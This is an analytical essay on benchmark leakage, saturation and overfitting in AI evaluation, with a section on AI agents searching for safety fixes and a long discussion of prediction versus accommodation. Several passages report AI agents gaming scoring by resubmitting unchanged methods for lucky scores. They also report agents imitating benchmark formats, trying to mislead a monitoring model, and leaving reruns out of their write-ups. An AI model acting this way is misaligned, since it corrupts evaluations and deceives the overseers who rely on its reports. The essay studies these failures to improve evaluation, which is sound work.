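The matching rule can also produce false alarms. For all four models, it flagged 13–14% of WinoGrande as leaked, because the benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, and a model shown one sentence can write its partner. The paper also warns that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean.

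### Secret and renewed tests

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, although keeping a test secret is the usual answer to leakage. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by its estimated standard error to get R, then calculate a saturation index of exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top scores are nearly equal. The index was at least 0.7, which they classify as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

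This result is weak evidence about leakage, because saturation has other causes. Scores may bunch together because the models have all mastered the task, so a secret test could saturate quickly and still give accurate scores. Leakage can even spread scores out, as it did when ERNIE led the other base models by 5 points.

The comparison is also weak because it includes only eight private benchmarks. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, the share in a sample of eight would typically be off by about 18 points by chance, so the comparison could miss a substantial benefit of secrecy. The index also sets a low bar for saturation, because it treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. A 500-item test with top scores near 80% would count as highly saturated if its top five models were within about 7 points of each other, although 7 points is almost three standard errors when calculated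 with all 500 items. Akhtar and colleagues found that using the full n kept the benchmarks in a similar order but left only 18% of them in the same category.

Their result shows that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful for comparing the best models. Angulo and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, because secrecy prevents only the first of their five types. A private test written from published case reports has already leaked before anyone uses it. Repeated scoring can also gradually reveal a secret test.

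Replacing the questions deals with some of the remaining types. Questions written after a model's training ended can't have leaked directly, though they may follow a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure that generates the questions, so that anyone can make a new set, and reporting scores on altered versions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and hidden subsets that change over time. New questions must be as difficult as the old ones, which proved hard to achieve with ImageNet. Replacing questions also doesn't stop a model from searching for answers during the test.

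### The direction of the error

When a test of dangerous ability leaks into a model's training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is. A company that relied on an inflated SWE-bench Verified score might add safeguards that the model doesn't yet need, which is wasteful but cautious. Similarly, a model that finds a walkthrough for a hacking exercise hasn't shown that it could break into a system that has no walkthrough.

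When a test of safe behaviour leaks into training data, the model looks safer than it is. A model trained on a published list of harmful requests may refuse everything on the list and still help with similar requests elsewhere. Baszta's developers avoided this error with their Polish filter by dropping the test that overlapped with their training data. Training on TruthfulQA's questions can likewise make a model look more honest than it is.

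SWE-bench Verified also had tests that rejected correct repairs. Unlike the leak, these tests understate a model's ability and therefore its danger. The two errors can partly cancel, as when a model that could have repaired the code anyway passes an unfair test only because it remembers the required function name. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a score of 80% could overstate or understate autonomous ability.

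When researchers evaluate a safety method rather than a model, a leaked test of dangerous ability can make the method look better than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and an unlearning method disrupts that memory. The model's score falls, and the method appears to have removed dangerous knowledge, even if the model can still explain the same facts when asked differently. A leaked usefulness test can also hide damage that a method causes. A model that can recite GSM8K's answers may still score high after a safety method has damaged its ability to do mathematics.

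## AI agents searching for safety methods that score well

Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent overfitting if developers can try enough methods, and AI agents can now try many of them cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for ways to correct ten safety failures in small language models, then compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the study's three researchers work.

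### The failures and the tests

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. They let the agents tune to some tests and held another back.

| Failure | Model | Tests used for tuning | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen3.5-2B | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
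| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two attacks) | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | MACHIAVELLI (two measures), InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench |
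| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | Llama-3.2-3B | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact, and longer-conversation versions | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench items on EU data law |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | Tests of chasing a revealed score or reward, and of rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI (reward against ethics) |
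| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a calibration test, AbstentionBench | SciQ science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. Each agent repeated this loop:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
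3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send it to a separate evaluator, which returns its result on each tuning test, a combined score, and a pass or fail for general ability.
6. Post the result and code for the other agents to build on.

The result on each test is the share of the gap that the method closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The combined score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if the score on even one test does not improve.

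The agents knew each tuning test's name, what it measured and the untrained model's score on it, but they did not see its questions. They never learned which test was held out, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they knew that a held-out test existed. According to the main text, the agents' instructions never mentioned one, but the template in an appendix does. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agents would have looked for methods that generalise without being warned about a held-out test.

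An agent can overfit a benchmark using only its scores, as Blum and Hardt showed with their coin-flip attack. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent can't overfit a benchmark whose questions it never sees.

### Unequal tries for agents and people

The 28 researchers each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The table combines these ideas with the agents' results. Its figures come from an earlier version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

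| Failure | Agents' attempts | Gap closed by agents' best method | Human ideas | Gap closed by best human idea, before the ability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 0 | |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 23% |
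| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 0 | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 0 | |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The attempts add up to 1,660, although the paper's other analyses count 1,601.

The agents outscored the researchers on all seven failures, but they had many more tries. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it. The agents usually made more than 150 attempts and saw the scores as they went. The scoring rule also puts untested ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea scores zero overall if even one test doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' figure.

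Other results suggest that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated attempts. Five agents working together took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give its own honest answers even under pressure. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new searches from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups reached similar scores. The agents were free to abandon the human ideas, so this doesn't show that people and agents have equally good ideas. Comparing them at equal effort would require giving the human researchers as many scored attempts as the agents had.

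A summary by Anthropic makes the difference look larger, reporting that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The 85% is an average of the winners from several searches, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best of each gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the humans.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. Suppose a failure has four tuning tests of 200 questions each, and the untrained model scores 50% on all of them. Suppose also that 150 methods are equally good and their errors are independent. The best-scoring method would then look, on average, about 9 points better than it is if the methods close a quarter of the gap, and about 6 points better if they close 80%. Luck therefore can't explain most of the agents' gains, but it could explain part of the 14-point lead on deception.

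### Results on tests the agents did not tune to

Each leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. But the paper shows the held-out scores only as bars, without values, so readers can't calculate exactly how much of each gain carried over.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods. The chosen methods' gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results come from the same held-out tests that helped pick the methods, so they are not a fully independent check.

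Petri, an auditing tool, was the only test not used to tune or choose the methods. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and talks with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every combination of failure and conversation length. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods that ranked lower on the leaderboard.

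| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winners did little or no better than methods from the middle of the leaderboard. The extra tuning may have fitted the benchmarks without making the models safer, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that small models may have little room for further improvement, or that progress may have continued too slowly for this audit to detect. With four methods per failure, we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. Still, the results suggest that one high-scoring method's lead over another is weak evidence that it is safer.

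The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from searches tuned to only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used for tuning. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Three more teams of agents each tuned a model to a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been tuned to, the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

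### Losses of general ability

To pass the ability check, a method could not cause a statistically clear drop in scores on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems or 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. But scores on GSM8K fell 10 points with the reward-hacking method and 5 points with the social-bias method.

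IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten is strong evidence of a real loss. The check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The true losses may be slightly larger than the measured ones, because a method that scored well on these questions by chance was more likely to pass.

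The paper doesn't report how often the ten winning methods refuse harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of the 67% gain on jailbreaks came from refusing more often. The agents did find that shortcut in other experiments. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, with Petri as the tuning target, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best method that passed scored 21.6 and barely met the limit on refusals.

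### Attempts to exploit the scoring

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

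The paper doesn't estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, so the true rate may be higher than the detected 2.4%. The rule against resubmitting a method removes only part of the luck, because agents can still get a lucky score by trying many slight variations of one technique. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same basic technique.

### Overstated results in Epoch AI's study

Agents can also mislead readers by leaving things out of their reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a study in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

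OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements outside the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The write-ups also described new mechanisms at length without making clear that these had little effect or came from earlier work.

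This single task doesn't show how often agents write misleading reports. But METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had already detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

In Chen and colleagues' study, a separate program scored the methods, and the agents had to describe each method before they knew its result. These rules make it harder to change a method's description after it fails. Yi and Gosai (2026) also use hidden tests to score agents' submissions on 45 AI research tasks in *Introducing RSI Bench*. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap to a perfect score.

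### What cheap search changes

Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding training, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000, including training, to run nine agents for a total of 800 hours. At these prices, a developer can try thousands of variants instead of dozens. The three jailbreak teams alone proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them.

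The boost that luck gives to the best score grows slowly with the number of attempts, as in the earlier honesty example. Quirks of the test are a bigger problem, because a longer search is more likely to find a method that exploits them. Agents can also find methods that barely pass every side check, as happened with the limit on refusals.

The same agents can make the evidence easier to check. Software can save every attempt with its code and score, so readers can see how many variants failed and how much the scores varied. Researchers can then test a sample of the methods on fresh data, as Chen and colleagues did with Petri, to see where higher benchmark scores stop leading to safer behaviour.

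Agents can also write new tests, but these may not be fully independent evidence. In this study, Claude models developed the methods, ran the Petri audits and judged the results, so they may share blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, especially where results are hard to check. Tests written by people or by unrelated models would reduce this risk.

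When searches are cheap, developers can also repeat them, which matters because results can vary a lot between runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' internet access but kept the survey of earlier research, the best sycophancy score rose from 23.3% to 29.4%. They did not conclude that internet access was harmful, because repeated runs of the same set-up had differed by more than those 6.1 percentage points. The ranking of two rival methods could likewise depend on chance if their developers each ran only one search. Giving both methods the same number of attempts and repeating each search several times would show whether the difference between them is larger than the variation between runs.

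## Whether data used for tuning can also count as evidence

Even when developers publish every attempt, readers have to decide whether the scores used to choose a method are also evidence that it works. Philosophers of science have long argued about the general form of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument to a nineteenth-century dispute. William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant. The alternative to prediction is accommodation, or building or adjusting a hypothesis to fit existing data.

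Tuning is a kind of accommodation in which the hypothesis is a claim about a method, for example that steering a model in a certain way makes its answers more honest. Philosophers have offered four main views on how far a tuned score can support such a claim.

### Worrall's rule against double counting

On the strictest view, data used to build a hypothesis can never support it. In 1984 Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson objected that the data could have come out differently, and that a given hypothesis either fits them or doesn't, regardless of how someone arrived at it.

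Worrall (2010), in *Error, tests and theory confirmation*, defends a narrower rule. It separates a general theory from its free parameters, the values it leaves open. Data that set a parameter support the resulting version of the theory over its other versions, but only on the assumption that the general theory is right. They do not support the general theory itself. That requires use-novel data, which played no part in building the hypothesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, use-novel data may be old and well known. Worrall asks whether the theory needed the data to fix its parameters, so the researcher's intentions make no difference.

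Li and colleagues used 81 TruthfulQA questions to tune inference-time intervention, the honesty method that pushes a model's internal activity in a "truthful" direction. They chose the number of attention heads to steer and the strength of the push. Under Worrall's rule, the answers to those 81 questions support the chosen settings over others if steering works at all, but they don't show that it works. The gains on three other tests do support the claim that steering works, because Li and colleagues didn't use those tests to build or tune the method. This seems right, since those gains are also better evidence that the method helps beyond TruthfulQA.

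The rule works less well when a tuned gain is very large. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question honesty test, the best of 20 useless variants could easily gain 3 points but would almost never gain 6. Yet a strict ban disregards both gains as evidence that the general approach works.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show when the rule holds exactly. They compare two formulas for predicting z from x and y, each with three free parameters:

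- M: z = ax + by + c
- N: z = dx + ey² + f

If the observations contain no error, three of them are enough to fix the parameters. In the example, M becomes z = −2x + 4y and N becomes z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7, and both fit the three observations exactly. If every parameter setting was equally likely at the start, these observations favour neither formula. A fourth observation, with x = 3, y = 4 and z = 10, is use-novel, meaning it was not used for tuning. It fits M, but N gives about 11.1, so only this observation separates the two.

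Benchmark scores contain random error, so no observation completely settles a parameter or refutes a formula. Each new observation can change both the best settings and the comparison between M and N, so there is never a point where tuning is finished and the remaining data can be used only for testing.

Steele and Werndl also discuss Gerhard Schurz's more charitable reading of the rule, which applies it only to theories that could fit any data. The name search that passed TOFU, the unlearning test with invented authors, comes close to being such a theory. It would refuse questions that name the authors on any list it was given, so its success is not evidence of what the model has forgotten. Inference-time intervention is different, because pushing the model's activations in a random direction barely helped.

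### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method of fitting fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain errors, so even a good theory will almost never fit them perfectly, and an unusually close fit can be a sign of overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because a theorist can't overfit data that played no part in building the theory. But on this view, prediction has no special value of its own, and researchers can guard against overfitting in other ways.

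One way is the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for its free parameters. For n observations and p parameters, the version for small samples is:

score = misfit + p / n + p(p + 1) / (n(n − p − 1))

The misfit measures how improbable the observations are under the model's best settings, and a lower total score is better. Steele and Werndl apply the formula to six invented observations. A model with three parameters fits slightly better than one with two, with a misfit of 3.64 against 3.65. But the three-parameter model's penalty is 1.50 against 0.67, so the simpler model has the better total, 4.31 against 5.14. The same six observations are used to set the parameters and to choose between the models, and the penalty corrects for this reuse.

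Leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to all the observations but one and predicts the one left out, also favours the simpler model here. Both approaches use all the observations in the final fit. Permanently holding some back would waste information about the best settings, so accommodation can be useful. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) also argues that it can have an advantage over prediction.

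Safety developers can rarely use the Akaike formula directly, because it corrects for the number of adjustable parameters but not for the number of variants tried. Twenty wordings of an instruction may contain no adjustable parameters, yet picking the best one still inflates its score. The closest equivalent to the Akaike correction is to subtract from that score the gain expected by chance from picking the best of 20 wordings that have no real effect.

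Hitchcock and Sober's view fits Hu and Tang's results on self-rewriting instructions. The final selection scores were much more inflated with 16 selection questions than with 256. A ban on double counting would treat the two set-ups alike, because both used the selection questions to choose the instruction, even though the larger set protected much better against overfitting.

Their view is less helpful when a method relies on a shortcut. Cross-validation and the Akaike criterion estimate performance on new data from the same source. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier passed cross-validation on TruthfulQA using only surface features such as length and negation. Hitchcock and Sober could fairly reply that the classifier had not overfitted, since its accuracy carried over to new questions of that kind. But then guarding against overfitting isn't enough to support a claim about honesty.

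### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that the important question is whether a test would have caught the error, not whether someone used the data twice. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

1. The data fit the hypothesis.
2. If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit.

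Whether a hypothesis meets the second condition depends on how the researcher arrived at it. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from a sample and reports a range of two standard errors on either side. The range fits the data by design, but only about 5% of ranges produced this way miss the true average. The reported range therefore passes with a severity of about 0.95.

Suppose instead that the researcher keeps collecting data until the range excludes zero. In the standard case, this is certain to happen eventually even if the true value is zero, so the same kind of range now has much lower severity. Some AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study did something similar when they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score.

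Hitchcock and Sober objected that the severity requirement can't separate good double counting from bad. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 cm and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 cm wide. She was certain to find some width that fitted her reading, so if severity depends on whether she could have failed to find one, her reliable measurement gets a severity of zero. If severity is instead calculated as though she had chosen "between 149 and 151 cm" in advance, her measurement gets a high severity, but so does the result of a researcher who tests 20 possible effects and reports only the one that looks significant.

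Mayo calls this a false dilemma, because severity depends on how often a procedure leads to a false conclusion. If the desk were 200 cm wide, Marsha would have correctly reported about 200 cm. Her procedure always produces a width, and that width is rarely wrong. The researcher's procedure is much less reliable. If none of the 20 effects exists and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. The severity of the reported result is therefore only about 0.36.

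This reply answers the objection, but it means nobody can assess a result without knowing what else the researcher tried. Mayo accepts this and puts the burden on researchers to show that they have tested a hypothesis well. Steele and Werndl still find it unclear whether the requirement separates the cases as she intends.

In the honesty example, the severity of a 3-point gain is 0.97 for one variant fixed in advance, 0.56 for the best of 20 and 0.05 for the best of 100. For a 6-point gain from the best of 20, the severity is above 0.99. These figures apply to the claim that the method helps at all on questions of this kind. The second group's claim to have the better method is poorly supported, because the group's one-point lead would appear about half the time even if every variant from both groups were useless.

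Severity also explains why fresh questions may not be enough. Mayo writes on the blog Error Statistics that use-novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. New TOFU questions written with the same prompt would be use-novel for the name search, but they couldn't expose a false claim that the model had forgotten an author.

Mayo also warns against explaining away every failure. Sun found no gain from inference-time intervention, perhaps because Sun used a much weaker push than Li and colleagues. That explanation is reasonable, and repeating the experiment with a stronger push would test it. But if the method's supporters blamed a difference like this for every failed replication, they would keep believing in the method whether or not it worked.

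### Steele and Werndl's Bayesian account

In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that the same data can both set a model's parameters and support that model over a rival. They compare hypotheses by the likelihood ratio. If a hypothesis has several possible settings, the probability it gives the data is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each setting was before anyone saw the data.

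Suppose hypothesis A gives the data a probability of 0.3. Hypothesis B has ten equally likely settings. One gives the data a probability of 0.9, and the other nine each give it 0.05. B's average probability for the data is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The table shows the results for someone who starts with equal confidence in A and B.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the data | Probability it gives the data | Probability after the data |
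|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.30 | 69% |
| B, best setting | 5% | 0.90 | 21% |
| B, other nine settings together | 45% | 0.05 | 10% |

B's best setting fits the data three times as well as A does, but the data favour A over B as a whole by 0.3 / 0.135, or about 2.2 to 1. If B is true, the data also show which setting to use, because they raise the probability of the best one from 10% to 67%. A single calculation gives both results, so using the data for both purposes does not count them twice in a harmful way.

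How much tuning weakens the evidence for B depends on how plausible the winning setting was beforehand. If B's supporters had good independent reasons to give it a probability of 50%, B's average would be 0.475 and the data would favour B by about 1.6 to 1. At a probability of about 29%, the data would favour neither hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Maynard Keynes made a related point in 1921. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and Keynes thought that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger.

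The starting probabilities must not already reflect the data. A developer who sees which setting won and then calls it the obvious choice has used the data twice. A reader who has already moved towards A because of these results can't multiply by 2.2 again, because counting the same evidence twice would give a ratio of 4.9.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanations someone considers. The 33-point gain from inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA is strong evidence that the intervention has some effect, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that it merely encourages answers in a style TruthfulQA rewards, because that could also produce a large gain. On the Bayesian account, the result is weak evidence of honesty because of this rival explanation, not because Li and colleagues reused the questions.

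Some rival explanations may not have occurred to anyone. Steele and Werndl group these into a "catch-all" hypothesis and acknowledge that it is very difficult to estimate how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true. Data can therefore favour one tuned method over another without showing that either does what its developers claim.

### Climate models fitted to one temperature record

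Philosophers and climate scientists have debated these questions most directly over climate models, where many rival models have to match the same record of past temperatures. Physics alone leaves some quantities very uncertain, such as how strongly aerosols (small particles in the air) cool the planet, so modellers often adjust these quantities until a model fits the observations.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, took a position close to Worrall's in a 2013 report. It stated that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation" and that closely related quantities provide only weak tests. Steele and Werndl (2016) quote this passage in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* and argue that ordinary climate research doesn't always follow it.

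Their example is a 2007 study by Stone and colleagues, who tried to explain temperature changes from 1940 to 2005 using four influences: greenhouse gases, sulfate emissions, volcanic aerosols and solar radiation. Earlier modelling had given the pattern of warming or cooling from each influence, but not its strength. Stone and colleagues modelled the observed temperatures as the sum of the four patterns, each multiplied by an unknown strength, plus random error. Leaving out different combinations of influences gave 16 models.

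Stone and colleagues used the temperature record to estimate the strength of each factor's effect. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for greenhouse gases, sulfates and volcanic aerosols, and they concluded that the model with just these three was best. Steele and Werndl draw a weaker conclusion, that the record counts against any model that omits one of the three. Even on their view, the data used to estimate the strengths were also grounds for rejecting 14 of the 16 models.

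Data used to tune two models do not always favour one over the other. In their 2013 paper, Steele and Werndl compare two families of models by Knutti and colleagues, both fitted to past air and ocean temperatures. In both families, the versions that fitted had the same range of aerosol effects, so the data favoured neither. If one family had needed an implausibly strong aerosol effect to fit, the data would have favoured the other.

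They accept that some tuning deserves suspicion. A modeller may add an adjustment only to hide an error elsewhere in the model, which improves the fit but makes the model less physically plausible. People also disagree about how closely modellers tune to the temperature record. RealClimate (2016), a climate science blog, disputed a claim that nearly all models match the twentieth-century record through precise tuning. Simulated warming for 1900–1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C across one major collection of models, too wide a range for precise tuning to that trend.

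Some climate scientists have a different worry, that past temperatures reveal little about a future climate unlike any on record. Steele and Werndl point out that keeping separate past data for tuning and testing would not solve this. Safety filters face a similar problem with new types of attack.

### A method tuned openly and lightly

Suppose no questions have leaked from the 1,000-question test, and a developer tries five wordings of an honesty instruction on it, publishes all five scores and reports that the best wording gained 4 points. If all five wordings were useless and their errors independent, the best would gain 1.8 points on average and would have about a 2.8% chance of gaining 4 or more.

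Under all four accounts, the scores can help choose between the five wordings, but the best wording's fit to the test, taken alone, can exaggerate the support for the general approach. A gain on relevant new questions would count as support under any of the accounts, as long as those questions could have exposed a failure.

They disagree about whether the 4 points already show that the approach works. On a strict reading of Worrall's rule, the 4 points don't support the approach, because the developer needed the scores to pick the wording. Worrall does count any data not needed for that choice as evidence. For example, the developer could choose a wording using 200 questions and test it on the other 800. Steele and Werndl object that this split discards information that could have improved the choice.

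The other accounts treat the gain as fairly strong evidence that the approach works on questions of this kind. Hitchcock and Sober's view supports accepting that claim once the developer corrects for choosing the best of five. By Mayo's standard, the claim passes with a severity of about 0.97. On the Bayesian account, the result is about 28 times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't, assuming a working approach would produce such a gain 80% of the time.

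These accounts can still give different answers depending on what the developer planned to do. Suppose the developer planned to try up to 100 wordings and stop at the first gain of 4 points, which came on the fifth try. If all 100 wordings were useless, this plan would produce such a gain with a probability of 0.44, so Mayo's severity falls to 0.56. For a Bayesian who has all five scores, the plan doesn't change how probable each hypothesis makes those scores, so the evidence is as strong as before. Developers can avoid this dispute by recording, before they see the first score, how many variants they will try.

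## How to compare two methods tuned to the same benchmark

Tuning methods to a shared benchmark can inflate their scores, change their ranking, or both. The seven cases differ in which of these happened.

| Case | What developers tuned | Main fault | Later check | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle | Image classifiers and competition entries | Little overfitting, though the new pictures were harder | New pictures; private test items | Image scores fell, but rankings mostly held |
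| TruthfulQA | Honesty methods | Narrow questions, with clues in the style of the answers | Other question sets; newer models under stricter controls | Both in part: some gains carried over, but leads shrank |
| TOFU and WMDP | Unlearning methods | Shortcuts in the format of the questions | Joined questions, changed answer options, another scoring rule | Both |
| Public prompt collections | Filters for harmful requests | Overfitting, mixed with harder prompts | 145 new prompts; whole collections held out | Both: the leader on public prompts came fifth of nine on new ones |
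| Chatbot Arena | Private variants of chatbots | Publishing only the best variant | Simulations; two identical copies of one model | Scores were slightly too high, and the ranking was a poor guide to developers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Language models | Leaked solutions and faulty tests | Task audit; probes for memorised answers | Scores; the effect on the ranking is unknown |
| AI agents' searches | Fixes for ten safety failures | Overfitting through many cheap tries | Held-out tests; simulated conversations | Gains lasted after tuning to several tests but not to one, and top places meant little |

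### What separates the cases

These seven cases suggest what a reader should check, but they can't show which feature protects a comparison best, because they differ in several ways at once. ImageNet, for example, had far more test items than TruthfulQA, many more possible answers and a single score.

The size of a gain mainly helps show whether it was luck. Small leads were unreliable everywhere, even on ImageNet. In another example, Sun reports that asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answers added 12.0 points on 100 TruthfulQA questions but only 3.1 on all 817. Sun also calculates that even a test with all 817 questions would reliably detect only differences of about 4.8 points or more. A large gain can still be specific to one test, as it was for the agents that tuned to a single prompt-injection benchmark.

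The variety of test items seems to matter more than their number. Truth detectors trained on a few examples from many datasets did better than those trained on TruthfulQA alone. Safety methods also generalized better when agents tuned them to three or four tests instead of one.

A ranking is easier to overturn when a benchmark has several criteria. The ranking of the same eight unlearning methods changed when researchers left privacy out of the combined score. Allouah and Duchi point out that limiting the number of supported comparisons would make a benchmark easier to reuse, but could leave some users unable to compare models on the tasks they care about.

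The last difference is how closely the test resembles the intended use. Kaggle's private items came from the same source as its public ones, so a method that scored well on the public items only had to generalize to similar items. Safety methods usually have to generalize much further, from a list of written questions to whatever people ask.

### Equal tuning

One method may beat another partly because its developer tried more variants or used training material that looked more like the test. Readers can rarely measure this advantage, but researchers can sometimes remove it by preparing every method the same way before the test.

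In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of the kind of test during training, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the training text. It can happen without any test item leaking, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

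They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference between old and new was small and not statistically significant.

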